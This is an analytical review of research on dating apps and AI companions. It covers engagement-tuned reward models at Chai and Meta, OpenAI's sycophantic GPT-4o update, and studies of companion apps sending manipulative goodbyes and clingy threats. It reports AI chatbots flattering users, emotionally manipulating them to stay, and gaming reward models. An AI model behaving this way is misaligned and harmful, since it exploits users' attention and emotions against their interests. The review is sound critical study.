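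A short calculation shows how strong this false correlation can be. Imagine a six-item scale on which five items measure only how much people use an app, *U*, and the sixth measures only how distressed they are, *D*. Assume that *U* and *D* are unrelated and vary equally. The total score is 5*U* + *D*, and its correlation with distress is

1/√(5² + 1²) ≈ 0.20.

If two of the six items measured distress, the correlation would be 2/√(4² + 2²) ≈ 0.45. In a comparison of two equally large groups, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a *g* of about 0.4, which is larger than the preprint's figure for body image. One item that measures distress could therefore produce an association as large as those researchers in this field take seriously. Items on real questionnaires measure distress less purely, so the false part of the correlation may be smaller.

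Thomas and colleagues call it tautological to predict harm from a measure of use that already includes harmful consequences. They recommend measuring app use and distress separately, then testing whether the two are related. They also recommend leaving scales that combine them out of future meta-analyses.

The scales are useful for deciding who needs help. A therapist has to know whether someone's swiping is interfering with their work, and psychiatrists likewise require real impairment or distress before diagnosing a disorder, so the questionnaire should include questions about harm. But it is a mistake to use the same score as evidence that swiping causes the harm.

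Some individual items are also better measures than the scales that contain them. One item on the Tinder scale measures how often people have spent "much more time on Tinder than initially intended". This captures unintended use, the first part of the harm pattern, fairly directly and without mentioning unhappiness. If researchers published results for each item, others could check whether people who spend more time than they intended are more distressed, without counting the distress twice.

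Even with better questions, it would be unclear whether using the apps lowers wellbeing or low wellbeing leads people to use them. The 29 papers reported 32 studies, only three of which were randomised experiments. All three varied how many potential partners people could choose from, and none assigned people to use or avoid a dating app. The other 29 studies were surveys that measured app use only once.

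### Which comes first

If the apps caused the whole gap in distress between users and non-users, new users should be no more distressed than non-users when they join, then get worse, and perhaps recover after leaving. If the gap were entirely a selection effect, it should exist before people join and stay about the same afterwards. If both the apps and selection contributed, the gap should exist at the start and then widen. None of the surveys described here measured the same people before and after they joined.

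Germain describes Fernanda, a 29-year-old who had deleted her dating apps two years earlier but reinstalled some after her friends began pairing off with people they had met online. She was soon juggling several conversations and checking her phone obsessively, and she felt lonelier than at any time in those two years. The apps may well have been responsible. But watching friends pair off can also make a single person lonely, and that was what sent her back to the apps. A survey would record only her app use and her loneliness, so it couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

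Western Sydney University reports that, in the Australian survey, people who used swipe apps more often, or had used them for longer, were more distressed. This pattern could arise even if more use doesn't cause more distress. People who find a partner tend to leave, so those who have been on an app for three years are disproportionately those for whom it hasn't worked. Distress may also lead people to use the apps more often, as it seemed to among Replika's heavy users.

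The Thai survey has a similar problem. Men who used the apps late at night had about twice the odds of psychological distress, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic and health differences. Late-night swiping might cause distress by cutting into sleep, but distress can also keep people awake and lead them to use their phones. Men who used more than three apps were also more distressed, but that link was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

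Selection and the app's effects can also reinforce each other. A lonely man joins Tinder, gets few matches, feels worse, and swipes more because a match would cheer him up. In that case, he joined because he was lonely, and the app is part of the reason he is lonelier now.

The evidence against a large average harm is stronger than the evidence for one. In the study here that comes closest to an experiment on access, the mental health of fraternity and sorority members improved slightly relative to other students after Tinder launched on American campuses. The week-long study of notifications also linked them to slightly better mood, though the study was tiny. Most of the evidence for harm comes from comparisons whose results could be explained by selection.

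A small average effect could still hide serious harm to some people. Suppose an app lowers the wellbeing of one user in ten by 0.5 standard deviations and raises everyone else's by 0.05. The average effect would be almost zero, and a study that reported only the average would miss the harm. The burnout study gives some reason to look for such harm among users who were already depressed, anxious or lonely, but it is too weak to establish that the apps made them worse.

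### An experiment to separate the explanations

According to an In-Mind article, an experiment on dating app addiction would be ethically difficult because it would mean trying to make people addicted. Testing the effect of access is easier. Researchers could recruit single adults who were about to install a swipe app, measure their wellbeing, and ask a random half to start immediately and the other half to wait six months. Both groups would get the same payment. Random assignment would rule out a selection effect.

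The researchers would record minutes of use from participants' phones instead of using a problematic-use scale. They would ask both groups the same questions about depression, loneliness and life satisfaction. Questions about being tired of dating apps would not work, because half the participants wouldn't be using one.

If the group with access ended up more distressed, the apps would be causing distress. If the groups ended up equally distressed, but the people who were most distressed at the start used the apps most, distress would be driving heavy use. The experiment could also find both effects. The researchers could check whether the apps harm people who were depressed at the start in particular by reporting their results separately.

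Researchers would have to keep surveying everyone, including people who found a partner or deleted the app, and compare the groups as originally assigned. Otherwise the experiment would have the same dropout problem as the burnout study. Some people would ignore their instructions. If 80% of the first group used an app and 20% of the waiting group did too, the assignment would have changed use by only 60 percentage points. Dividing the difference in wellbeing between the groups by 0.6 would then estimate the effect on the people whose use the assignment changed.

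To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment like this would need about 400 people in each group if everyone followed instructions, and about 1,100 if compliance were as poor as in the example. Six months might be too short for many people to find a partner, so the researchers should survey everyone again a year or two later.

Comparing these two groups would measure the effect of having access to the app, but not the effect of its design. The researchers could add a third group who started immediately but with notifications switched off and a daily time limit set on their phones, which wouldn't require the company's cooperation. If that group did better than the people using the app with its default settings, at least part of the harm would be due to features the company could change. Testing how the app ranks profiles would still require the company's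 help.

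## How AI companions are tuned to hold users

Premise 5's comparison of swipe apps with AI companions assumes that companies tune the companions for engagement. The evidence for this is better than it is for dating apps, because two chatbot companies have published their methods and the results of tests on their own users. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, did so in 2023, and Meta in 2026.

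### From chat logs to a reward model

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai trained its chatbots to keep people talking and coming back. They write that companies often aim to raise thirty-day retention, but each test of it takes thirty days, so they wanted a signal they could get from every conversation straight away.

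The researchers labelled each chatbot reply according to what the user did next. A reply was labelled 1 if the user answered it and 0 if it was the last in the conversation. (Labelling the last two replies 0 worked better, though the paper has an "X" where the size of the improvement should be.) Another label recorded whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply. Nobody had to read or rate the conversations, so the researchers could collect 50 million labelled examples.

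They then trained a small language model, called a reward model, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. For each user message, the chatbot produced four possible replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. This method left the chatbot itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning, a stronger method, adjusts the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring replies.

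Suppose Lena tells her companion that she has had a bad day at work and is going to bed. The reward model estimates a 20% chance that she will answer if the companion wishes her good night, and a 70% chance if it asks what her boss did this time, so the app shows her the question. Nobody at the company decided to keep Lena up, but a "good night" usually ends a conversation, so labelling replies by whether the user answers counts nearly every polite goodbye as a failure.

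The last step is an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares how much each group uses it.

### Longer chats and more return visits at Chai

In a thirty-day test on groups of at least 10,000 new users, Irvine and colleagues compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Thirty-day retention |
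|---|---|---|
| The user will answer | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day thirty, a 30% rise would bring the figure to about 13%. In shorter tests with more training data, conversations grew by 50% or more.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that users disliked hardly lengthened conversations but brought far more people back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not really differ, but the first and third probably do.

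*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, found a similar split. Users with very long sessions had fewer of them, while those who came back most often had shorter ones. These users chose how to use Zo, so long sessions may not have caused the rarer visits. Chai's test was randomised, and it shows that a company can greatly increase return visits with almost no change in the length of conversations.

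People may have returned because the chatbot was better, or because they had grown more dependent on it. Chai measured only how much people used the app, so its figures fit both explanations.

### Meta's AI characters

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers state their goal as improving "user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is the share of days, or other set periods, on which the average user engages at all, which is close to a measure of return visits. Depth is the total amount of engagement among people who engage at least once. It may be closer to session length, but the researchers don't say whether it counts minutes, messages or something else.

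Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared possible replies and picked the more engaging one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it in reinforcement learning. They also trained models to predict user behaviour, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used these predictions to help select good replies for the chatbot to imitate, but not directly in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could too easily learn to exploit them.

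After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions of the chatbot for a week each against the version then in use. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. One version raised breadth by 2.1%, mainly because Meta had trained it to send images without being asked.

Depth fell by 2.9% with the eighth version, even though the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 71% of the time on conversations from real users. The chatbot had learned to earn high scores without being more engaging, and it had also started using far more emojis. Meta's engineers now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. A reward model only estimates what holds people's attention, so training too hard on its scores can reduce engagement.

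Meta's chatbot also improved in ways that most users would welcome. It stuck to its character more reliably, refused fewer harmless requests and lectured people less. The published results don't separate the engagement gained from these improvements from any gained by making the chatbot harder to stop using. They also include no measure of how users felt, and a one-week test can't show whether people were still using the characters months later.

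Other companies have disclosed less. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as opaque. Tuning for engagement is therefore documented in this industry, but the public record doesn't show how much two of its best-known companies do it.

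### Training on approval

A company can also train a chatbot on what users say they like. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

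OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. It did not test the effect of each change separately, so the buttons may have caused only part of the problem.

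Before the release, an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had used such signals before the update. It regularly showed ChatGPT users two replies and asked which they preferred, and it had trained GPT-4o heavily on their answers, according to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, which appears to be press reporting copied by ziyunli. Some staff had warned against overusing these answers. Training on them may help explain why some users grew so attached to GPT-4o.

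The April update trained for approval, which is a different target from time spent, although critics sometimes cite the update as a case of training for engagement. Lena might give a warm "good night" a thumbs-up, but Chai's label would count it as a failure. An insult might make her write back furiously, which Chai's label would count as a success, even though she would probably give the insult a thumbs-down. At Chai, Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get the top rating of four stars, but it lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which could easily be chance.

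The two targets overlap, since people tend to keep talking to a chatbot they like. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, so usage may have counted in favour of releasing the update. But its account doesn't show that it trained the model to make conversations longer.

Both kinds of training share the weakness of relying on how people react within seconds or minutes. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's researchers ran into the same problem. They found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chatbot trained on those signals could learn to flatter.

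### What companions write when users say goodbye

Outsiders can see the messages a company's chatbot sends, though not its reward model. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave a conversation. It first measures how often they say goodbye. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

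The researchers then tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app. The paper calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real", but only the companions' replies came from the real apps.

Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative. They classed 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The researchers emphasise an average of 37%, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

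Many conversations end without a goodbye, so the share of all conversations with such a reply must be much smaller. If users of the five commercial apps said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and the apps replied as they did in the test, 4% to 9% of all conversations would include such a reply.

The paper lists this audit as one of its four experiments. In the other three, the researchers randomly assigned American adults to receive different replies. In the first of these, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye from a short list to send, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

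| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on real apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
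| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

(On the real apps, another 3% of the manipulative replies simply ignored the goodbye. Some replies fitted more than one type.)

The researchers' headline figure, that manipulation raises engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, comes from replies that promised "one more thing". People who received these replies sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral reply. They also stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16, so the largest effect in the experiment was 82 extra seconds.

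People stayed for this reply because they were curious, not because they expected to enjoy the conversation. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the effect was the same after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance. The other manipulative replies made some people angry enough to write back. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and found that three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. One participant, whose chatbot had written that it was physically holding them back, replied "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

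This is good evidence that a single message can keep people chatting after they say goodbye without giving them anything they enjoy, which comes close to the first part of the harm pattern. But the participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and they were in a paid study with nowhere else they had to be. Someone who has to get up for work might ignore the message, while someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to resist.

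The experiments also didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day. The ratings in the last column suggest that a clingy reply could lengthen a session but lose the user later. The promise of "one more thing", however, kept people longest without making them significantly more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested these replies for their effects on both session length and quitting would therefore choose teasing over threats.

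### Sixteen romantic relationships

Four scripted messages can't show how a companion behaves over months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people with a current or past romantic chatbot relationship that began when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

Participants described companions that ended nearly every message with a question, asked for reassurance and declared their love early. One man told his ChatGPT-based companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. While visiting her human boyfriend, a woman who used Character.AI received notifications, one of which asked why she was with a person and not her companion. Another woman's companion blocked her whenever they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day,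 after which she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The quarrel that leads to a payment screen is the clearest example, because the company's gain and the user's loss are both easy to see. Follow-up questions are much harder to classify, because a good friend also asks how someone's day went, and one participant said that talking more about his low mood had made him feel better.

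The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited people through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, partly by approaching those who had already posted about their relationships, and participants chose which messages to share. People with dramatic stories may have been more likely to take part.

It also can't show that companies intended what participants saw, although Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Several participants were dating general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), apparently about the same 16 people, explains that the researchers included these products because people form relationships with them too. A chatbot asked to play a devoted girlfriend may act needy because it is playing that role.

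When one woman tried to end her relationship with a companion on Character.AI, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. The threat frightened her, and the company could have blocked it. But another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill man from a novel the woman hadn't read, so the threat may have come from the book rather than from any attempt to retain her.

### Written, learned or copied

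A message such as "please don't leave" can have several origins. Someone at the company may have written it, or told the chatbot to act that way. The chatbot may have learned in training that such messages get replies. Or it may be imitating novels, films and break-up messages in its training text. Knox and colleagues likewise list commercial incentives, badly chosen optimisation targets and training data as separate possible causes of harmful traits.

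Some features are plainly deliberate, because someone has to decide to set a daily message limit, add a payment screen or let companions send notifications. By contrast, the company behind the sycophantic update produced behaviour that it didn't want and soon removed.

Imitation is hard to rule out as a source of clinginess in chatbots. Chai trained its chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland, and characters in novels often make a scene when someone leaves. Clinginess might also spread the way emojis did in Meta's chatbot. Meta's researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

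De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the manipulative goodbyes came from. They take the absence of such goodbyes on Flourish as a sign that a company's intentions matter. This is plausible, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its subject and characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may have had possessive personalities. The choice of characters can't explain everything, because Replika gives each user a single companion and still had a 31% rate of manipulative goodbyes.

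Two of the audit's findings are evidence against careful optimisation as the main cause of these messages. The most common type, "You're leaving already?", was among the least effective at keeping people, while the most effective type was fairly rare. Chai, which had published a method that counts goodbyes as failures, also had the lowest rate of these messages among the five commercial apps. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and the published one, choosing the best of four replies, is a mild form of training. Still, if training for longer conversations were the main cause, Chai would be unlikely to have the lowest rate.

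A company could test whether rewarding continued conversation makes a chatbot beg users to stay by training two copies, only one of them with that reward. Both copies would play the same characters and receive the same goodbyes. If only the rewarded copy begged, removing the reward would solve the problem. If both did, the company would have to train the chatbot to let users leave.

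## What AI companions do to their users

A chatbot that keeps people talking may still do them good, so researchers have to measure what happens to the users. The evidence is better than for swipe apps, because several teams have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or do something else, or to talk to different versions of one. But these trials lasted a month at most, and participants typically chatted for only a few minutes a day, compared with Claypool's figure of as much as 93 minutes a day for Character.AI.

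### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) has the most favourable results. The researchers, led by De Freitas, had different participants chat with an AI companion, a human stranger, or a chatbot that posed as a person by taking longer over longer replies and showing the notice "Jessie is writing...". According to *AI Companion Apps, Loneliness, and the Way Back to Humans*, a blog post by Chou, a design consultant, fifteen minutes with the companion lowered loneliness by about 20 percentage points, compared with 19 for talking to a stranger and far less for watching YouTube videos. People who used a companion every day for a week were about 16 points less lonely than people who had no such conversations.

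Feeling better right after a chat has some value, but a person can still be just as lonely the next week. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested for lasting relief with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, one group texted daily with another first-year student, picked at random. A second group texted with Sam, a chatbot built to act like an ideal friend. A third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students in the first two groups had to send at least one message a day and exchanged about eight to ten on average, according to Gizmodo.

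404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a stranger. Students who texted Sam, a chatbot, did no better than those who kept a journal. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and that students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after journaling.

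Li's explanation is that people also need to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any. Another possible explanation is that each student in the human group had gained an acquaintance, who could suggest meeting for lunch. These students were the most likely to continue their daily routine after the trial ended.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The week-long experiment compared the companion with no interaction at all, while Li compared Sam with a journal. If any small daily task makes people in a study feel a little better, that effect would be counted as a benefit of the chatbot in the first comparison but not in the second. With about a hundred students in each group, Li's trial could easily have been too small to detect a benefit of a tenth or two of a standard deviation.

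The researchers stress that their trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, adds that students have many chances to meet people, so an AI companion might help someone isolated more, such as an elderly person. None of the trials described here tested that.

Some of the largest reported benefits come from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which Chou also describes. About 90% were lonely, and about 30 (3%) said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway. But if even a few of those 30 are right, the benefit to them could outweigh a slight loss of wellbeing among many other users.

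### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The OpenAI and MIT study that Claypool cites was a randomised trial, but the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or about anything they chose.

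Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people are better off with or without it. Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The design comparison is more useful. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Part of this gap may be because listening takes longer than reading. Among people who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT, those with either voice were less lonely, less emotionally dependent on it and less prone to problematic use than those with text. The differences were small, with coefficients of −0.03 for the engaging voice and −0.04 for the neutral one on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

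So the version that people used most did not produce the worst results. However, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time leaves out the effect that critics of engaging design worry about most: the engaging voice might keep people talking for longer, and every extra minute might make them a little lonelier. To include that effect, researchers would compare everyone who got the engaging voice with everyone who got text, however long they talked.

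The heavy use that Claypool points to was associated with more loneliness (coefficient 0.03) and less socialising (−0.05). Heavier users were also more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT (0.10) and reported more problematic use (0.04). Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting scores, which removes part of the selection effect. But participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes a day, and their average daily use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

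People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The difference in loneliness could be due to chance, because its *p*-value (0.02) was not far below the usual threshold for significance and the researchers tested many combinations of version, topic and outcome.

### Chatbots that act like friends

The best trial of chatbot design is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford. The researchers made five versions of one chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. To do this they used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity or subtracted from it. Adding it made the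 chatbot joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, talk about itself and show an interest in the user, which the researchers call "relationship-seeking" behaviour. Subtracting it made the chatbot businesslike.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered more questions a month later.

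| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
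| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Emotional health here combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and social connections. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. Even at the lower end of the interval for emotional health, a randomly chosen user of a warm version would be worse off than a randomly chosen user of a cold one only about 51% of the time.

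A month with a warm chatbot made people more attached to it and keener on AI companionship, but left their health about the same. It improved their mood right after each conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than a cold chatbot did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues are most concerned that people's enjoyment of the warm versions faded while their attachment grew. In some addictions, people likewise keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern because they became sadder about conversations ending while rating the chatbot as less likeable and engaging. About a quarter of people would meet these criteria if both ratings rose or fell at random, so the figure is not alarming on its own. The difference between versions is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23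 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one more person for every 11.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. That may be a normal reaction to an ending. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but on average, users of warm versions were no more likely to do so than users of cold ones.

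People became most attached to the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that moderately warm version. A company would probably lose users' interest if it made its chatbot as affectionate as possible, but it could test different levels of warmth to find the one that attaches people most.

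The chatbot's memory, a feature mentioned in New York's law on companion chatbots, made almost no difference to attachment or health, but the topic of conversation did. People who discussed personal matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics improved emotional health and discussing personal matters had no effect. This is less certain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

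### Access, design and amount of use

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Group without a chatbot | Required use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Companion or another activity | Yes | One conversation, or daily for a week |
| Li | Chatbot, human partner or journal | Yes | At least one message a day |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | No | At least 5 minutes a day |
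| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | No | 5–10 minutes each weekday |

The first two trials mainly test the effects of having access to an AI companion, and the last two test the effects of its design. None of them tests heavy use, because none randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily use.

The design trials also don't quite test the effects of optimising a chatbot for engagement. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth, rather than training it to make people talk for longer or come back more often, as Chai did. They also set the length of the conversations, and a trial with ten-minute conversations won't detect harm from a companion that keeps people up until two in the morning.

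### Time with other people

Surveys of people who already use companions cover heavier and longer use than experiments do, but they lack random assignment. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it more intensively had higher wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.27), while those who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing (−0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25).

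The questionnaire may partly explain the first result. Its measure of intensity included how proud people were of using chatbots as well as how often they used them, and people who are proud of a hobby probably tend to be happier. The Tinder scale has the opposite fault, because it counts distress as part of problematic use. When the researchers analysed chat histories from 237 of the users, more intensive use was no longer associated with higher wellbeing.

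The second result could be a selection effect. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and loneliness was part of the wellbeing score. The link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. Zhang and colleagues say this could be because relying on a chatbot makes people worse off or because unhappy people rely on one more. They found no sign that companionship from a chatbot made up for having a small social circle.

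Only 12% of these users said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner". Asking only for the main reason will therefore miss many people who use the product partly as a companion.

In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same team then looked at whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

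The researchers estimate the effect of crowding out by multiplying two associations. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each extra standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. The estimated loss of wellbeing is therefore 0.17 × 0.15, or roughly 0.025 standard deviations, which is tiny.

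Even that estimate depends on the order of events, and the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. Suppose Nina's best friend moves to another city. She sees fewer people, feels worse, and starts talking to Character.AI in the evenings. Her answers would fit the crowding-out theory, although the chatbot took no time away from her friend. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to survey people several times in the same year and check whether chatbot use rises before time with people falls.

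The 63% dropout rate adds to the doubt. Nearly all the people who dropped out had left the survey platform, which is not very worrying in itself. But people with lower wellbeing in the first survey were more likely to complete the second, while intensive users were less likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction works only for differences they measured or modelled correctly.

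A larger study by Folk and Dunn, which Chou summarises, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Lonelier people later used social chatbots more, and people who increased their use later became lonelier. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found associations in both directions. If influence runs both ways, a survey taken at one time will overstate the chatbots' effect on people, but the true effect won't be zero.

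I find it plausible that chatbots replace some of the time heavy users would have spent with other people, since those hours must replace some other activity. But that activity might be watching television, and none of the studies cited here measured what people would otherwise have done with the time.

### Replika users before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to follow people over a longer period. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" on Replika's main forum, then collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The final analysis covered nearly 2,000 active users, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

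The researchers matched these users with similar people in three other groups: users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had never posted about AI assistants. They used difference-in-differences, as Büyükeren and colleagues did for Tinder, to compare how the groups' language changed. After joining the forums, Replika users wrote more about grief and about other people. They also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

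This is stronger evidence than a single survey because it includes the period before people joined. But someone might use Replika for months before first posting in a Replika forum, so the first post may not show when they started using the app. The forum may also change what people write. A man who has been lonely for years may first mention it when he finds a place where others talk about it, and his posts would look lonelier even if he felt better.

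Many people may also turn to Replika just as their lives are getting worse. In one post the researchers paraphrase, a person who was losing friends and living on a fixed income asked whether Replika could help. Matching people on their earlier posts doesn't account for a bereavement or break-up that happened the week before they joined.

The team also interviewed 18 companion users. Some said their companion had given them emotional support and confidence with other people, while others had withdrawn from people or relied on it too much. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that a companion's constant support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which take more effort. If so, companions could still crowd out time with friends even when a person has plenty of free time, because seeing friends would have become less appealing.

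### Attachment and addiction

De Freitas argues that companion users show all four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment, according to the Harvard D3 Institute. They stay close to the companion, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw enough security from it to get on with their lives. Part of the evidence is a study of only 14 Replika users. But *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some users of another companion app, Soulmate, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it closed.

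None of the four signs is evidence of addiction, since most people would show all four towards a husband or wife. Addiction also requires that people lose control over their use and that the use damages their lives. Critics of the term "chatbot addiction" say there is too little evidence of such damage.

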